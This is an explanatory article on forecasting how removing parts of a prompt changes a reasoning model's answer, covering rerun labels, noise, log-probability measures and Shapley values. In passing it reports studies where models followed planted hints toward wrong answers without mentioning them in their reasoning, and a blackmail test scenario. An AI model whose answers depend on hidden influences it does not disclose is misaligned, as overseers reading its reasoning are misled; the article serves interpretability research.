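# Predicting how removing parts of a prompt changes a reasoning model's answer

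## What it means for an answer to depend on part of a prompt

A language model is a program that writes a reply to a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A prompt can contain instructions, documents, rules and a question, and people who rely on the reply may want to know which of these it depended on. The direct test is to delete one part, run the model again and compare the answers. For reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, this test is slow and its results are noisy, so researchers have begun to predict its outcome from a single run.

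Take a prompt with four numbered facts:

1. The ferry to the island leaves at 9:00.
2. On Sundays it leaves one hour later.
3. Today is Sunday.
4. The ferry is blue.

Suppose the question in a prompt is when the ferry leaves today, and the model answers 10:00. Someone then deletes each fact from the prompt in turn and runs each shortened prompt once.

| Fact deleted | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 10:00 |
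| 1 | Unknown |
| 2 | 9:00 |
| 3 | 9:00 |
| 4 | 10:00 |

On this showing the answer depended on the first three facts and not on the colour of the boat.

The target model is the model whose answers are under study. A segment is a removable part of the prompt, such as a numbered fact, a sentence, a rule or an item of evidence. Input ablation means removing or masking one or more segments and observing what the model then does. For example, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compare a model's outputs on a question about the first US president with and without the extra line "Hint: B". Such a line is a hint, a suggested answer that experimenters plant in a prompt to see whether the model follows it. A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, and a transcript is the prompt, trace and answer of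 one complete run.

### An answer is a draw from a distribution

One run per row is too few because the answer can vary between runs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally samples one token according to those probabilities. A reasoning trace can involve thousands of these samples, and an early one can change the reasoning that follows. The final answer is therefore also a random sample. It comes from the answer distribution, which is how often each answer appears when the same prompt is run many times.

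The spread can be wide even when overall performance looks steady. Xiao (2026), in *Route-Verify-Vote*, ran one reasoning model 16 times on the same 1,000 questions. The share of correct answers barely moved, staying between 68.9% and 72.3% in the runs with a recorded score, yet all 16 runs agreed on only 457 questions. Any two runs differed on 179 to 248 of them, and on 214 on average. So an experimenter who deleted a wholly idle sentence from every prompt, and compared one run before with one run after, should expect about a fifth of the answers to change anyway. (These were hard questions, each asking for the exact set of correct options out of four. Easier ones would presumably give fewer false alarms.)

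A model's replies to the same prompt can still vary at temperature zero, the setting that replaces random drawing with always taking the most probable token. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent a model in non-reasoning mode the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits of the sum. On a shared server, that order varies with how many other requests arrive at the same moment. Routines that fix the order made all 1,000 replies identical but ran more slowly.

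Long reasoning magnifies these small differences. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. In the usual 16-bit arithmetic, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve set-ups, compared with under two points for the two models that do not reason at length. The reasoning model's replies varied in length by about 9,000 tokens.

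Even if a model repeated the same reasoning every time it was given the same prompt, a changed answer after deleting a sentence would not prove that the answer depended on what the sentence said. Deleting even an irrelevant sentence alters the computation from the start, which may lead the model to reason differently.

A change in the answer therefore has to be described in terms of probabilities. Suppose the model answers the full ferry prompt ten times and gives 10:00 every time. Without fact 3, it gives 9:00 six times, 10:00 three times and "unknown" once. The Sunday rule is still in the prompt, and in some runs the model assumes that it must apply. Removing fact 3 lowers the probability of the original answer from about 1 to about 0.3. This drop is the counterfactual sensitivity of the answer to that segment.

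In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace is not enough to support causal claims about a reasoning model, and they judge hints by how often the model gives the hinted answer over many runs. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice exam questions, each 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They counted a hint as effective if it raised the share of runs with the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points, and 40 questions met that threshold. In any single hinted run, the model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Even with 100 runs per condition, a rise that barely meets the threshold may be partly due to chance.

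### Causing an answer and supporting it

Facts 1 to 3 both cause and support the answer 10:00, so the two relations are easy to confuse. But a sentence that the model misreads can cause an answer without supporting it. Suppose we replace the fact about the boat's colour with "Until last year the ferry left at 8:00", and the model now answers 8:00. Deleting the new sentence changes the answer back to 10:00, so the sentence caused the mistake. Yet nothing in the prompt supports 8:00 as today's departure time.

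Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the two relations in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative source supports a statement, while a contributive source influenced the model that produced it. They were thinking of sources in the model's training data. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to the prompt in *ContextCite*. Their main argument for studying contribution is that when a model misreads a fact in the prompt, a search for support may find nothing, while a search for causes finds the fact it misread. A careful reader can check corroboration by comparing two pieces of text, without knowing which model wrote the answer, but contribution depends on the particular model and has to show in its behaviour.

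Real examples of this occur in simple models. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from film reviews and measured the effect on a classifier that grades reviews from very negative to very positive. One strongly positive review reads "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Erasing "bonehead" raised the probability the classifier gave to the correct grade, because the word had pushed the classifier away from what the review as a whole conveys. Erasing "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" had the same effect.

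Conversely, a segment can support an answer without contributing to it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation passage which states that the command df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library for handling data. The passage supports an answer that says the same. But a model that learned the fact in training may give that answer without the passage, and a deletion test will then score the passage near zero. Deletion tests measure only whether the *text* of a segment contributes to the response, which Trinh and colleagues distinguish from whether the *knowledge* in it does.

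Trinh and colleagues also show how much the scores can shift with what a model knows. Four scoring methods ranked the segments of a prompt by importance, once for an ordinary model and once for a copy trained further on documents that covered some of the same material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical. Further training changes more than a model's knowledge of those facts, so prior knowledge may not explain all of the difference. Trinh and colleagues treat the shift as a failure, which it is for someone verifying a claim, who needs the supporting passage whatever the model already knew. But for someone predicting what will happen when the passage is removed, a score near zero is correct if the model already knew what it says. Forecasts of deletion tests concern contribution in this narrow sense, meaning the effect of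 having the text in the prompt.

### From grey squares to long reasoning

The idea of testing whether something matters by removing it is much older than reasoning models. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects it with the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. The paper shows that 26 existing methods for explaining machine-learning models all work by simulating the removal of some of the input. The methods differ in how they remove it, which model behaviour they measure and how they turn the results into a score.

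In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus removed parts of a picture by covering them one at a time with a grey square. They monitored the classifier's output to find out whether it had located the object or was relying on the background. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did the equivalent with words, and also trained a search procedure to find the smallest set of words whose erasure changes the classifier's decision. These tests were easy to repeat because the classifier processed each altered input once and returned its probabilities, without generating text or sampling at random.

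Language models reply in whole passages, which are harder to compare than labels. Instead of generating new replies, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much less probable the original reply became when they removed sentences from the prompt. But a sentence in the prompt can also affect the reply indirectly, by shaping an early step that then shapes a later one. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises earlier methods for adding up only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token, and proposes a graph that also tracks influence through the text already generated. A reasoning trace can contain several thousand tokens of such text. The straightforward way to include both direct and indirect influence is to delete the segment and let the model reason again from the beginning, enough times to estimate the answer distribution.

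### Why predict a removal, and what the task is

Having the model reason again from the beginning takes a lot of compute, and the amount grows with the number of segments. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran their target model ten times on every shortened prompt. Their 81 test prompts from RuleTaker, a collection of synthetic logic problems, contain 11,740 measured segments, or about 145 per prompt. Each problem therefore takes about 1,450 extra runs of up to 8,000 tokens each. Even their mathematical word problems, which have about 14 segments per prompt, need about 140 extra runs each.

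Delay is a separate problem from the amount of computation. An operator may want to withhold a doubtful answer, flag it or send it to a human reviewer, and has to decide while the user is waiting. Running all the shortened prompts in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Auditors who examine a system over thousands of inputs have more time, but they have to run the model for every removal on every input.

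Prediction still requires enough reruns to train forecasters, the separate models that make the predictions, and to check whether the predictions are accurate. After that, forecasters can make predictions about each new transcript without reruns.

Levy and colleagues state the task formally. Let *M* be the target model and *P* a prompt. One run produces the transcript τ = (*P*, *R*, *A*), where *R* is the reasoning trace and *A* the final answer. Let *S*(*P*) be the set of removable segments of *P*, and let *P*₋ₛ be the prompt without segment *s*. The forecaster receives τ and predicts, for each *s* in *S*(*P*), how much removing *s* reduces the probability that *M* answers *A*. Each prediction is a number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster must make it without running *M* on any *P*₋ₛ.

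In the ferry example, the forecaster would see one transcript that ends with the answer 10:00. If facts 1 and 2 are as decisive over many runs as they looked in that one, the ideal forecast is 1 for each, 0.7 for fact 3 and 0 for the colour of the boat.

The definition refers to the answer in this particular transcript, so if the model gave an unusual answer, the forecast is about that unusual answer. A removal that makes the answer *more* likely scores 0, just like a removal that does nothing. The definition covers one segment at a time, so it does not describe the effect of removing two segments together. It also doesn't specify what the model would answer instead. Li, Guo and colleagues ask for the new answer as well as whether the answer would change.

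Someone also has to decide what counts as a segment. Levy and colleagues removed one statement at a time from the logic problems, one paragraph from the word problems, and one bullet point of evidence from FEVEROUS, a collection of factual claims to check against Wikipedia. Their forecaster scores the segments it receives and does not identify their boundaries. Larger segments mean fewer effects to predict, but a high score for a paragraph doesn't show which of its sentences mattered.

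The same scheme applies to a hint with little change. The hint is the segment, the transcript comes from the prompt that contains the hint, and the number to forecast is the probability that the model would have answered differently without it.

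## Measuring a removal by rerunning the model

Levy and colleagues reran their target model to measure how much removing segments from 5,628 prompts changed its answers. They used these measurements as labels to train their forecaster and to grade its predictions, so errors in the labels affect both.

### From a prompt to a label

Suppose a prompt asks whether some evidence supports the claim that a bridge opened before 1900. The evidence is a list of five bullet points, one of which gives the opening date as 1894. The model must choose between A (supports), B (refutes) and C (not enough information). The measurement goes as follows:

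1. Split the prompt into segments. Here each bullet point is a segment, and the claim and instructions stay in every version.
2. Run the original prompt ten times.
3. Delete one bullet point and run the shortened prompt ten times. Put the bullet point back and do the same with the next.
4. Extract the final answer from every run, and set aside any run that has none.
5. Compare how often the original answer appears before and after each deletion.

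The sampling settings matter in steps 2 and 3. Levy and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens more strongly than the model's raw probabilities do, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens once the others add up to 95% of the probability. A higher temperature would make the answers vary more, so a label describes a model at particular settings.

Step 4 can go wrong even though it sounds trivial. Levy and colleagues' software searches only the text after the reasoning trace, trying a short list of patterns in order, such as a boxed letter or the words "final answer is". For word problems, if nothing else matches, it takes the last number in the reply, so it could extract 3 from "That comes to $16.50 for 3 days". Two numbers match only if they are exactly equal, so 16.67 and 16.667 count as different answers. "Unknown" also counts as a separate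 answer.

A run is valid if it finishes its reasoning within 8,000 tokens and gives an answer that the software can extract. Levy and colleagues required at least five valid runs of the original prompt and of each shortened one. On every dataset, at least 98.6% of runs reached an answer within the limit. But the failures may not be random. If deleting a segment makes a problem unsolvable and the model reasons past the limit in six of its ten runs, that segment gets no label, even though removing it had a drastic effect.

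Let *c*_orig be the share of valid original runs that give the original answer, and *c*_removed the share of valid runs that still give it after the deletion. The label is

clip((*c*_orig − *c*_removed) / *c*_orig, 0, 1)

where "clip" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Suppose the model answers A in nine of ten runs of the bridge prompt, and in three of ten once the opening date is gone. The label for that bullet point is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or about 0.67. If a different deletion raises the count from nine to ten, the formula gives −0.11 before clipping and 0 after it.

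Dividing the drop by *c*_orig expresses it as a fraction of the answer's original frequency. An answer that falls from seven runs in ten to none scores 1, as does one that falls from ten in ten to none.

The label also depends on how many answers are possible. Suppose a model always gives the right answer, and a deletion reduces it to guessing. On a true-or-false problem, it will still give the original answer half the time, so the label is about 0.5. The label is about 0.67 if there are three possible verdicts, and close to 1 on a word problem, where a guess could be any number. Labels from different kinds of question are therefore not strictly comparable.

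### How noisy ten runs are

If the true chance of an answer is *p*, the share of *n* runs that give it has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.8 and ten runs, this is 0.13. The label is computed from two such shares, and the standard error of their difference is √(0.016 + 0.016), or 0.18. Dividing the difference by the original rate of 0.8 raises the standard error to about 0.22.

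An idle segment is one whose removal leaves the true rate at 0.8, so its label should be 0. Without clipping, chance would push the estimate above zero about as often as below, and the errors would roughly cancel over many segments. Clipping turns the negative errors into zeros and keeps the positive ones. For a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the average after clipping is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With σ = 0.22, idle segments get an average label of about 0.09.

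The normal curve is only approximate for ten runs, but an exact calculation that includes Levy and colleagues' 70% rule (described below) also gives 0.09. By the same calculation, 22% of idle segments would receive a label of 0.2 or more.

All segments of a prompt share the same ten original runs, so their errors are related. If the model's true rate of giving its usual answer to a prompt is 0.8, the labels of its idle segments average 0.20 when that answer appears in all ten runs, but 0.02 when it appears in only seven. Measuring more segments of the same prompt doesn't cancel this error, because the error raises or lowers all their labels together.

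If the model gives the same answer every time, with or without the segment, the label is exactly 0. Spurious influence is therefore concentrated in prompts where its answers vary between runs.

More runs reduce the error slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of their number. With 100 runs per version, the number Macar and colleagues used for their hints, the average label of an idle segment in this example would be about 0.03. Keeping the unclipped values also helps, because their errors can cancel in an average. Running a second batch on the original prompt and scoring it as if it came from a removal shows how much apparent influence arises by chance.

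### What the 70% rule leaves out

Levy and colleagues kept a prompt only if one answer appeared in at least 70% of its valid original runs. They wanted the labels to reflect the effect of omitting a segment rather than the ordinary variation between runs. The rule reduces this noise because a rate near 1 varies less than a rate near 0.5.

But it excludes every prompt on which the model is seriously divided. If a model answers "supports" in five runs and "refutes" in five, a user might particularly want to know which piece of evidence tips it one way or the other, but the data include no such cases. The data also don't show what causes rare answers, such as one the model gives one time in ten, because the label for each prompt that passes refers to the dominant answer. A forecaster's accuracy on these labels therefore measures only how well it predicts changes to fairly settled answers.

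The rule also admits some prompts whose true rate is below 0.7, because it applies to the observed rate. A prompt whose true rate is 0.6 has a 38% chance of reaching seven out of ten. When it does, its observed rate averages about 0.76, while the runs with an idle segment removed still average about 0.6. The idle segment would therefore score about 0.2 on average, even without clipping. Experimenters could avoid this by using one batch of runs to decide whether to keep the prompt and a fresh batch to calculate the labels.

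### How noise limits the score of any forecaster

Imagine a forecaster that knows the true sensitivity of every segment. Its predictions would still not match the labels perfectly, because the labels contain chance errors that nobody could predict. If those errors are unrelated to the true values, the best achievable correlation is approximately

√(*V*_true / (*V*_true + *V*_noise))

where *V*_true is the variance of the true sensitivities across segments and *V*_noise the variance of the errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit is 0.89. If they differ less, with a standard deviation of 0.15, it is 0.71. (Clipping makes the errors depend somewhat on the true values, so these figures are approximate.)

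The limit can be much lower for rank correlation, which Levy and colleagues use as their main measure. Rank correlation compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the labels. Suppose one segment in ten is decisive, meaning the model never gives its original answer without it, and removing any other segment has no effect, so the model still gives that answer 80% of the time. With ten runs per version, a perfect forecaster's predictions would have an ordinary correlation of about 0.92 with the labels but a rank correlation of only about 0.56, because the labels for the other nine tenths of the segments differ only by chance.

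Levy and colleagues' own forecaster has this kind of gap on the RuleTaker logic problems, with an ordinary correlation of 0.97 and a rank correlation of 0.67. Label noise would produce such a gap, but so would ranking weak segments in the wrong order when their effects really differ.

Noise may not lower every score equally. Segments that don't affect the answer get higher labels in prompts where the model's answer varies between runs, so a forecaster could improve its correlation by recognising those prompts, without identifying which segments matter. Comparing predictions within each prompt, as well as across all prompts, would help separate the two skills.

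### Flips and distances between distributions

The simplest alternative to a graded label is a flip, a yes/no label for whether the answer changed. Li and colleagues compare the model's most likely next token with and without the hint. They don't need to sample because their target model answers a multiple-choice question immediately. For a reasoning model, the experimenter has to compare the most common answer in two sets of runs. On a true-or-false question, if the number of runs answering "true" falls from ten out of ten to six, the label records no flip. A fall from six to four does count as a flip, although the first change is twice as large.

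One remedy is to leave out borderline cases. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) count a shift of at least 50 percentage points as a change and a shift of at most 15 as no change, and they exclude shifts in between.

A distance between whole answer distributions can detect changes that Levy and colleagues' label misses. Suppose a model answers A in half its runs and B in the other half, and after a deletion it answers A in half and C in the rest. The label is 0 because the rate of A hasn't changed, but the distributions differ. A distance would also detect a removal that makes the original answer more likely, which the label misses too. However, a distance has no direction, so it doesn't show whether the removal made the original answer more or less likely.

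Long written replies are harder, because two of them are rarely identical. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare meanings instead. They sample equal numbers of replies to the original and changed prompts. A second model converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they use these lists to compute how similar any two replies are. They then compare the similarities between pairs of original replies with the similarities between original replies and replies to the changed prompt. The size of the effect is the distance between these two distributions of similarities, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum.

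A permutation test checks whether chance could have produced the distance between the two sets of replies. It pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new sets, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If few of these shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the change in the prompt probably had an effect. The test needs no further runs of the target model.

The distance alone can mislead, as a clipped label can. It can't be negative, so sampling noise tends to push it above zero. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. The four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, gave distances between 0.20 and 0.25, none of them statistically significant. A reader who saw only the 0.25 might have taken it for a modest effect. The comedian role gave a distance of 0.32, which was statistically significant.

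Researchers use similar distances when they resample individual sentences of the reasoning trace instead of parts of the prompt. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) restarts a model 100 times from a chosen point in its reasoning and compares the final answers with and without a given sentence.

### Reasoning again, or keeping the original text

All the measures so far (except Li and colleagues' single token) require new replies. A cheaper measure keeps the original reply, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did, and asks how probable it would have been without the segment. Let *Y* be the reply, including the trace and the answer. The measure is the drop in its log-probability,

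log *p*(*Y* | *P*) − log *p*(*Y* | *P*₋ₛ)

where *P* is the full prompt and *P*₋ₛ the prompt without segment *s*. To write a new reply, the model has to produce thousands of tokens one after another. To score an existing reply, it can process all the tokens at once, in a single forward pass. There is no sampling either, so the result has no sampling noise.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) apply this measure to reasoning models in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They delete one unit at a time, either a piece of the prompt or a step of the trace, and record how much less probable each later unit becomes, averaged over its tokens. The number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of units. They present the method as a way to explain the particular steps a user sees, rather than the range of traces the model might have written.

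In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) give another reason for keeping the same reply. Two replies to the same prompt can differ so much in wording and structure that it is hard to line them up and see what a change in the prompt did. They therefore score one fixed reply under two prompts and compare the probabilities of the possible next tokens at every position. In their experiments, the prompts describe a moral dispute, with or without the user's opinion that the author is in the wrong. Adding the opinion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but only 113 of the 500 replies they searched explicitly acknowledged it. Comparing probabilities can reveal the opinion's influence in the other replies.

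The fixed-response effect of a removal is the change in the probability of the original text. The fresh-reasoning effect, which Levy and colleagues' labels measure, is what happens when the model reasons again from the shortened prompt. The two can differ greatly, mainly because a trace often repeats parts of the prompt.

In the earlier example, a ferry leaves at 9:00, or an hour later on Sundays. Suppose the model's trace reads, "Today is Sunday, so the ferry leaves an hour after its usual time of 9:00. The ferry is blue, but that is irrelevant," and its answer is 10:00. If we delete "Today is Sunday" from the prompt but keep the trace, the model will almost certainly still answer 10:00, because the trace contains both the deleted fact and the conclusion the model drew from it. The fixed-response effect, measured on the answer alone, is therefore close to zero. But when the model reasoned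 again without that fact in the previous section's example, the share of runs that answered 10:00 fell from 100% to 30%.

Measuring the probability of the whole text instead of the answer does not solve the problem. This measure does detect the deletion, because the word "Sunday" in the trace becomes harder to predict. If its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.15, its natural log-probability drops by 1.8. But deleting "The ferry is blue" makes the word "blue" harder to predict too, and "blue" is harder to guess than "Sunday" when the prompt doesn't state it. If its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the drop is 4.5. By this measure the colour of the boat matters more than the day of the week, although deleting the colour would not change the answer.

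So keeping a trace that quotes the deleted sentence can hide that sentence's real influence on the answer or give an irrelevant sentence a high score. Neither problem arises when a model answers with a single token and no trace, because its reply has no earlier text that could repeat the deleted sentence.

The trace can also carry the influence of a deleted segment without quoting it. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces in which a model had followed a hint towards a wrong option without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the trace up to a cut-off point and let the model continue from there, 100 times for each cut-off. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted option, and the increase was usually gradual. The cut-offs ranged from keeping none of the trace, which corresponds to fresh reasoning, to keeping all of it, which corresponds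 to a fixed response. We would expect some increase from any trace that ends in that option, even without a hint, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much of the increase the hint caused. But it does show that deleting a hint from the prompt doesn't remove its effect if the reasoning it shaped stays in place.

The model may also be very unlikely to write the kept trace from the shortened prompt, and models can treat such text differently from their own. In a blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into traces to steer the reasoning. In 24.5% of cases, handwritten sentences had no effect on the lines that followed, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated itself at that point.

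### Splitting an effect into its two routes

The relation between the two effects can be written exactly. Let *x*ₕ be a prompt with a hint and *x* the same prompt without it. Let *c*ₕ and *c* be traces that the model writes from each. Write *p*(*x*, *c*) for the probability of the hinted answer, given a prompt and a trace. Averaged over traces, the fresh-reasoning effect of removing the hint is

*p*(*x*ₕ, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*) = [*p*(*x*ₕ, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ)] + [*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)]

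The first bracket is the fixed-response effect on the answer, which is the effect of removing the hint while keeping the trace. The second is the effect of replacing the trace. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9 with the hint and the hinted trace, 0.85 with the hinted trace alone, and 0.2 with neither. The fresh-reasoning effect is then 0.7, with 0.05 from the first bracket and 0.65 from the second.

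Zaman and Srivastava (2025) measured both routes in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* Their indirect effect is the second bracket above. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the trace written without it, which gives *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*). This differs slightly from the first bracket. They used only traces that a judging model classified as not mentioning the hint.

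With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, they found an indirect effect for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the model and the type of hint. With the professor hint, the direct effect was larger on two of the sets for gemma-3-4b-it, while the indirect effect was larger on two for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Across hints, the direct effect was generally larger when the prompt's metadata gave the answer away, and the indirect effect when black squares marked the suggested option. Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, had a negative indirect effect with the metadata hint, meaning that the traces it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

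The judging model had a recall of 31%, so it missed 69% of the traces that mentioned the hint. Some of the traces it classified as silent therefore probably mentioned the hint, and part of the indirect effect may come from those mentions. This weakens the evidence about silent influence. Even so, the balance between the routes varies too much for any constant factor to convert a fixed-response effect into a fresh-reasoning effect.

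The fixed-response effect is useful for finding which parts of the prompt made a particular response likely. The experimenter has to let the model reason again to learn what it would have answered without a segment.

### How many runs a prompt of 50 segments needs

Removing each of a prompt's 50 segments in turn gives 51 versions, including the original. Running each version ten times takes 510 runs, or up to about four million tokens at Levy and colleagues' limit. Measuring the fixed-response effect would take 51 forward passes over existing text.

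Ten runs per version are enough to find the decisive segments but not the moderately important ones. Testing many segments also creates false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 50 segments that have no effect would produce 2.5 false alarms on average. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, in this case lowering it to 0.1%. A stricter level requires more runs to detect the same effect.

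The table gives the approximate number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at that stricter level. The numbers come from the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

| True fall in the rate of the original answer | Runs of each version | Total runs for 50 segments |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.9 to 0.3 | 15 | 765 |
| From 0.8 to 0.6 | 171 | 8,721 |
| From 0.8 to 0.7 | 632 | 32,232 |

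The case in the middle row could take about 70 million tokens. Longer prompts may need more runs than their number of segments implies, because Rauba and colleagues found that changes are harder to detect in them.

Running the original prompt more often than each shortened version reduces the total number of runs needed for a given precision. Every comparison uses the original prompt, so extra runs of it improve all 50 labels. Increasing the runs of the original from ten to 70, while keeping ten of each shortened version, raises the total from 510 to 570. At a true rate of 0.8, the standard error of each difference then falls from 0.18 to 0.14, and the average label of an idle segment falls from 0.09 to 0.07.

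These totals cover only the removal of one segment at a time. If two segments state the same fact, removing either one alone may not change the answer, because the other remains. Finding such cases requires removing both together. Fifty segments form 1,225 pairs, so running each pair ten times would add 12,250 runs.

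## What deleting text can and cannot show

With enough runs, an experimenter can measure the effect of removing a segment almost exactly, but that effect may not reflect the segment's importance. A segment can have a sensitivity label of 0 even when the answer depends entirely on the fact it states.

### Repeated facts and jointly necessary facts

In the earlier ferry prompt, the ferry leaves at 9:00, or an hour later on Sundays, and today is Sunday. Suppose the prompt also includes the line "Yesterday was Saturday." Suppose too, for simplicity, that the model answers 10:00 if and only if the prompt implies it. Deleting "Today is Sunday" no longer changes the answer, because the model can work out the day from the new line. Deleting only the new line doesn't change the answer either. Both lines therefore score 0, although the model needs to know the day to answer 10:00.

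In the original prompt, without the extra line, the answer by contrast depends on both the Sunday rule and "Today is Sunday". Deleting either one eliminates the answer, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to 2 even though only one answer can be lost.

The table gives the probability of the answer 10:00 for every combination of each pair, with the rest of the prompt in place.

| | "Today is Sunday" and "Yesterday was Saturday" | The Sunday rule and "Today is Sunday" |
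|---|---|---|
| Neither line present | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first line present | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second line present | 1 | 0 |
| Both lines present | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one line | 0 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

When two lines of a prompt state the same fact, deleting one line at a time always leaves the other in place. The fact's influence shows when both lines are deleted, which single removals don't test.

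The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among players, uses all four combinations. Suppose the segments are added one at a time, starting from none. A segment's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the probability of the answer, averaged over all possible orders. The whole increase comes from the line added first in the case of the repeated fact, and from the line added last in the case of the jointly necessary facts. Each line is first in half the orders and last in the other half, so every value in the table is 0.5.

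Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give the general formula. For a segment *z* in a set *D* of *N* segments, the value is

φ(*z*) = (1/*N*) Σₖ Σ_S [*v*(*S* ∪ {*z*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1)

where *k* runs from 1 to *N*, *S* runs over all groups of *k* − 1 other segments, C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of such groups, and *v*(*S*) is here the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the segments in *S*.

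Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full prompt and the prompt with no segments, so no credit is lost or counted twice. But they don't show whether two segments can replace each other or are both needed, since the values are the same in both columns. They also predict the effect of a deletion poorly. Removing one line has an effect of 0 in one column and 1 in the other, while its Shapley value is 0.5 in both.

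The last row of the table does distinguish the two cases. The interaction of a pair is *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither). It is negative when the two segments provide overlapping information and positive when each depends on the other for its effect.

Repetition changes Shapley values too. If the Sunday rule, "Today is Sunday" and "Yesterday was Saturday" are all removable, the rule's value rises from 0.5 to 0.67, while that of "Today is Sunday" falls from 0.5 to 0.17. The model still uses the day of the week in the same way, but two lines now share the credit for supplying it.

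Calculating exact values also takes a lot of computation, because *N* segments form 2ᴺ groups. For 50 segments, that is about a thousand trillion prompts. Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating exact values for a simple nearest-neighbour classifier that stands in for the language model, so their values describe the model only indirectly. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to documents that a search system retrieves, notes that exact calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents. It also acknowledges that treating the documents as independent is unrealistic, because documents that answer the same query tend to overlap.

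### How often documents repeat a fact

Repetition is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long PDFs from a benchmark that lists the evidence for each answer. In 19.5% of their test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared, with the same value, outside the listed evidence. For example, one survey result appeared in a chart and the text beside it, then again in another chart and a sentence 27 pages later. A language model did the annotation, and two human reviewers found that it had missed some copies, which suggests a true rate of 30% to 33%. The rate also varied widely by document type, with 54% for questions about financial reports and 4% for those about tutorial slides.

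Yuan and colleagues then tested how this affects removal experiments. They gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy of the needed fact. They first hid the listed evidence, then hid every known copy as well. They used grey boxes for the three models that read page images and a marker for the one that read text. Depending on the model, 76% to 94% of the initially correct answers stayed correct when only the listed evidence was hidden, but only 20% to 53% did when every known copy was hidden too. Between 41% and 56% stayed correct after the first step and became wrong after the second. A test that removed one region at a time would have missed that these answers depended on the evidence.

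The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the design guaranteed a copy of the fact. The percentages therefore measure how badly single removals can fail when a fact is repeated, not how often they fail in general. Some answers survived even the second mask because the value was still visible in a figure or logo, so the true dependence may be greater.

Hiding one region of the prompt tests whether the answer depends on that region, while hiding every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test shows which copy the model read.

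To test whether an answer depends on a fact, an experimenter first has to find the fact's copies. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in the listed evidence, search the document for similar passages and check whether each one states the same fact. Hiding the passages it accepted closed 78% of the gap in effect between hiding the listed evidence and hiding every known copy, though the search found only about 55% of the pages with copies. A simpler rule, which hid every block of text containing the key number or phrase, removed the answer at least as reliably but covered three times the area.

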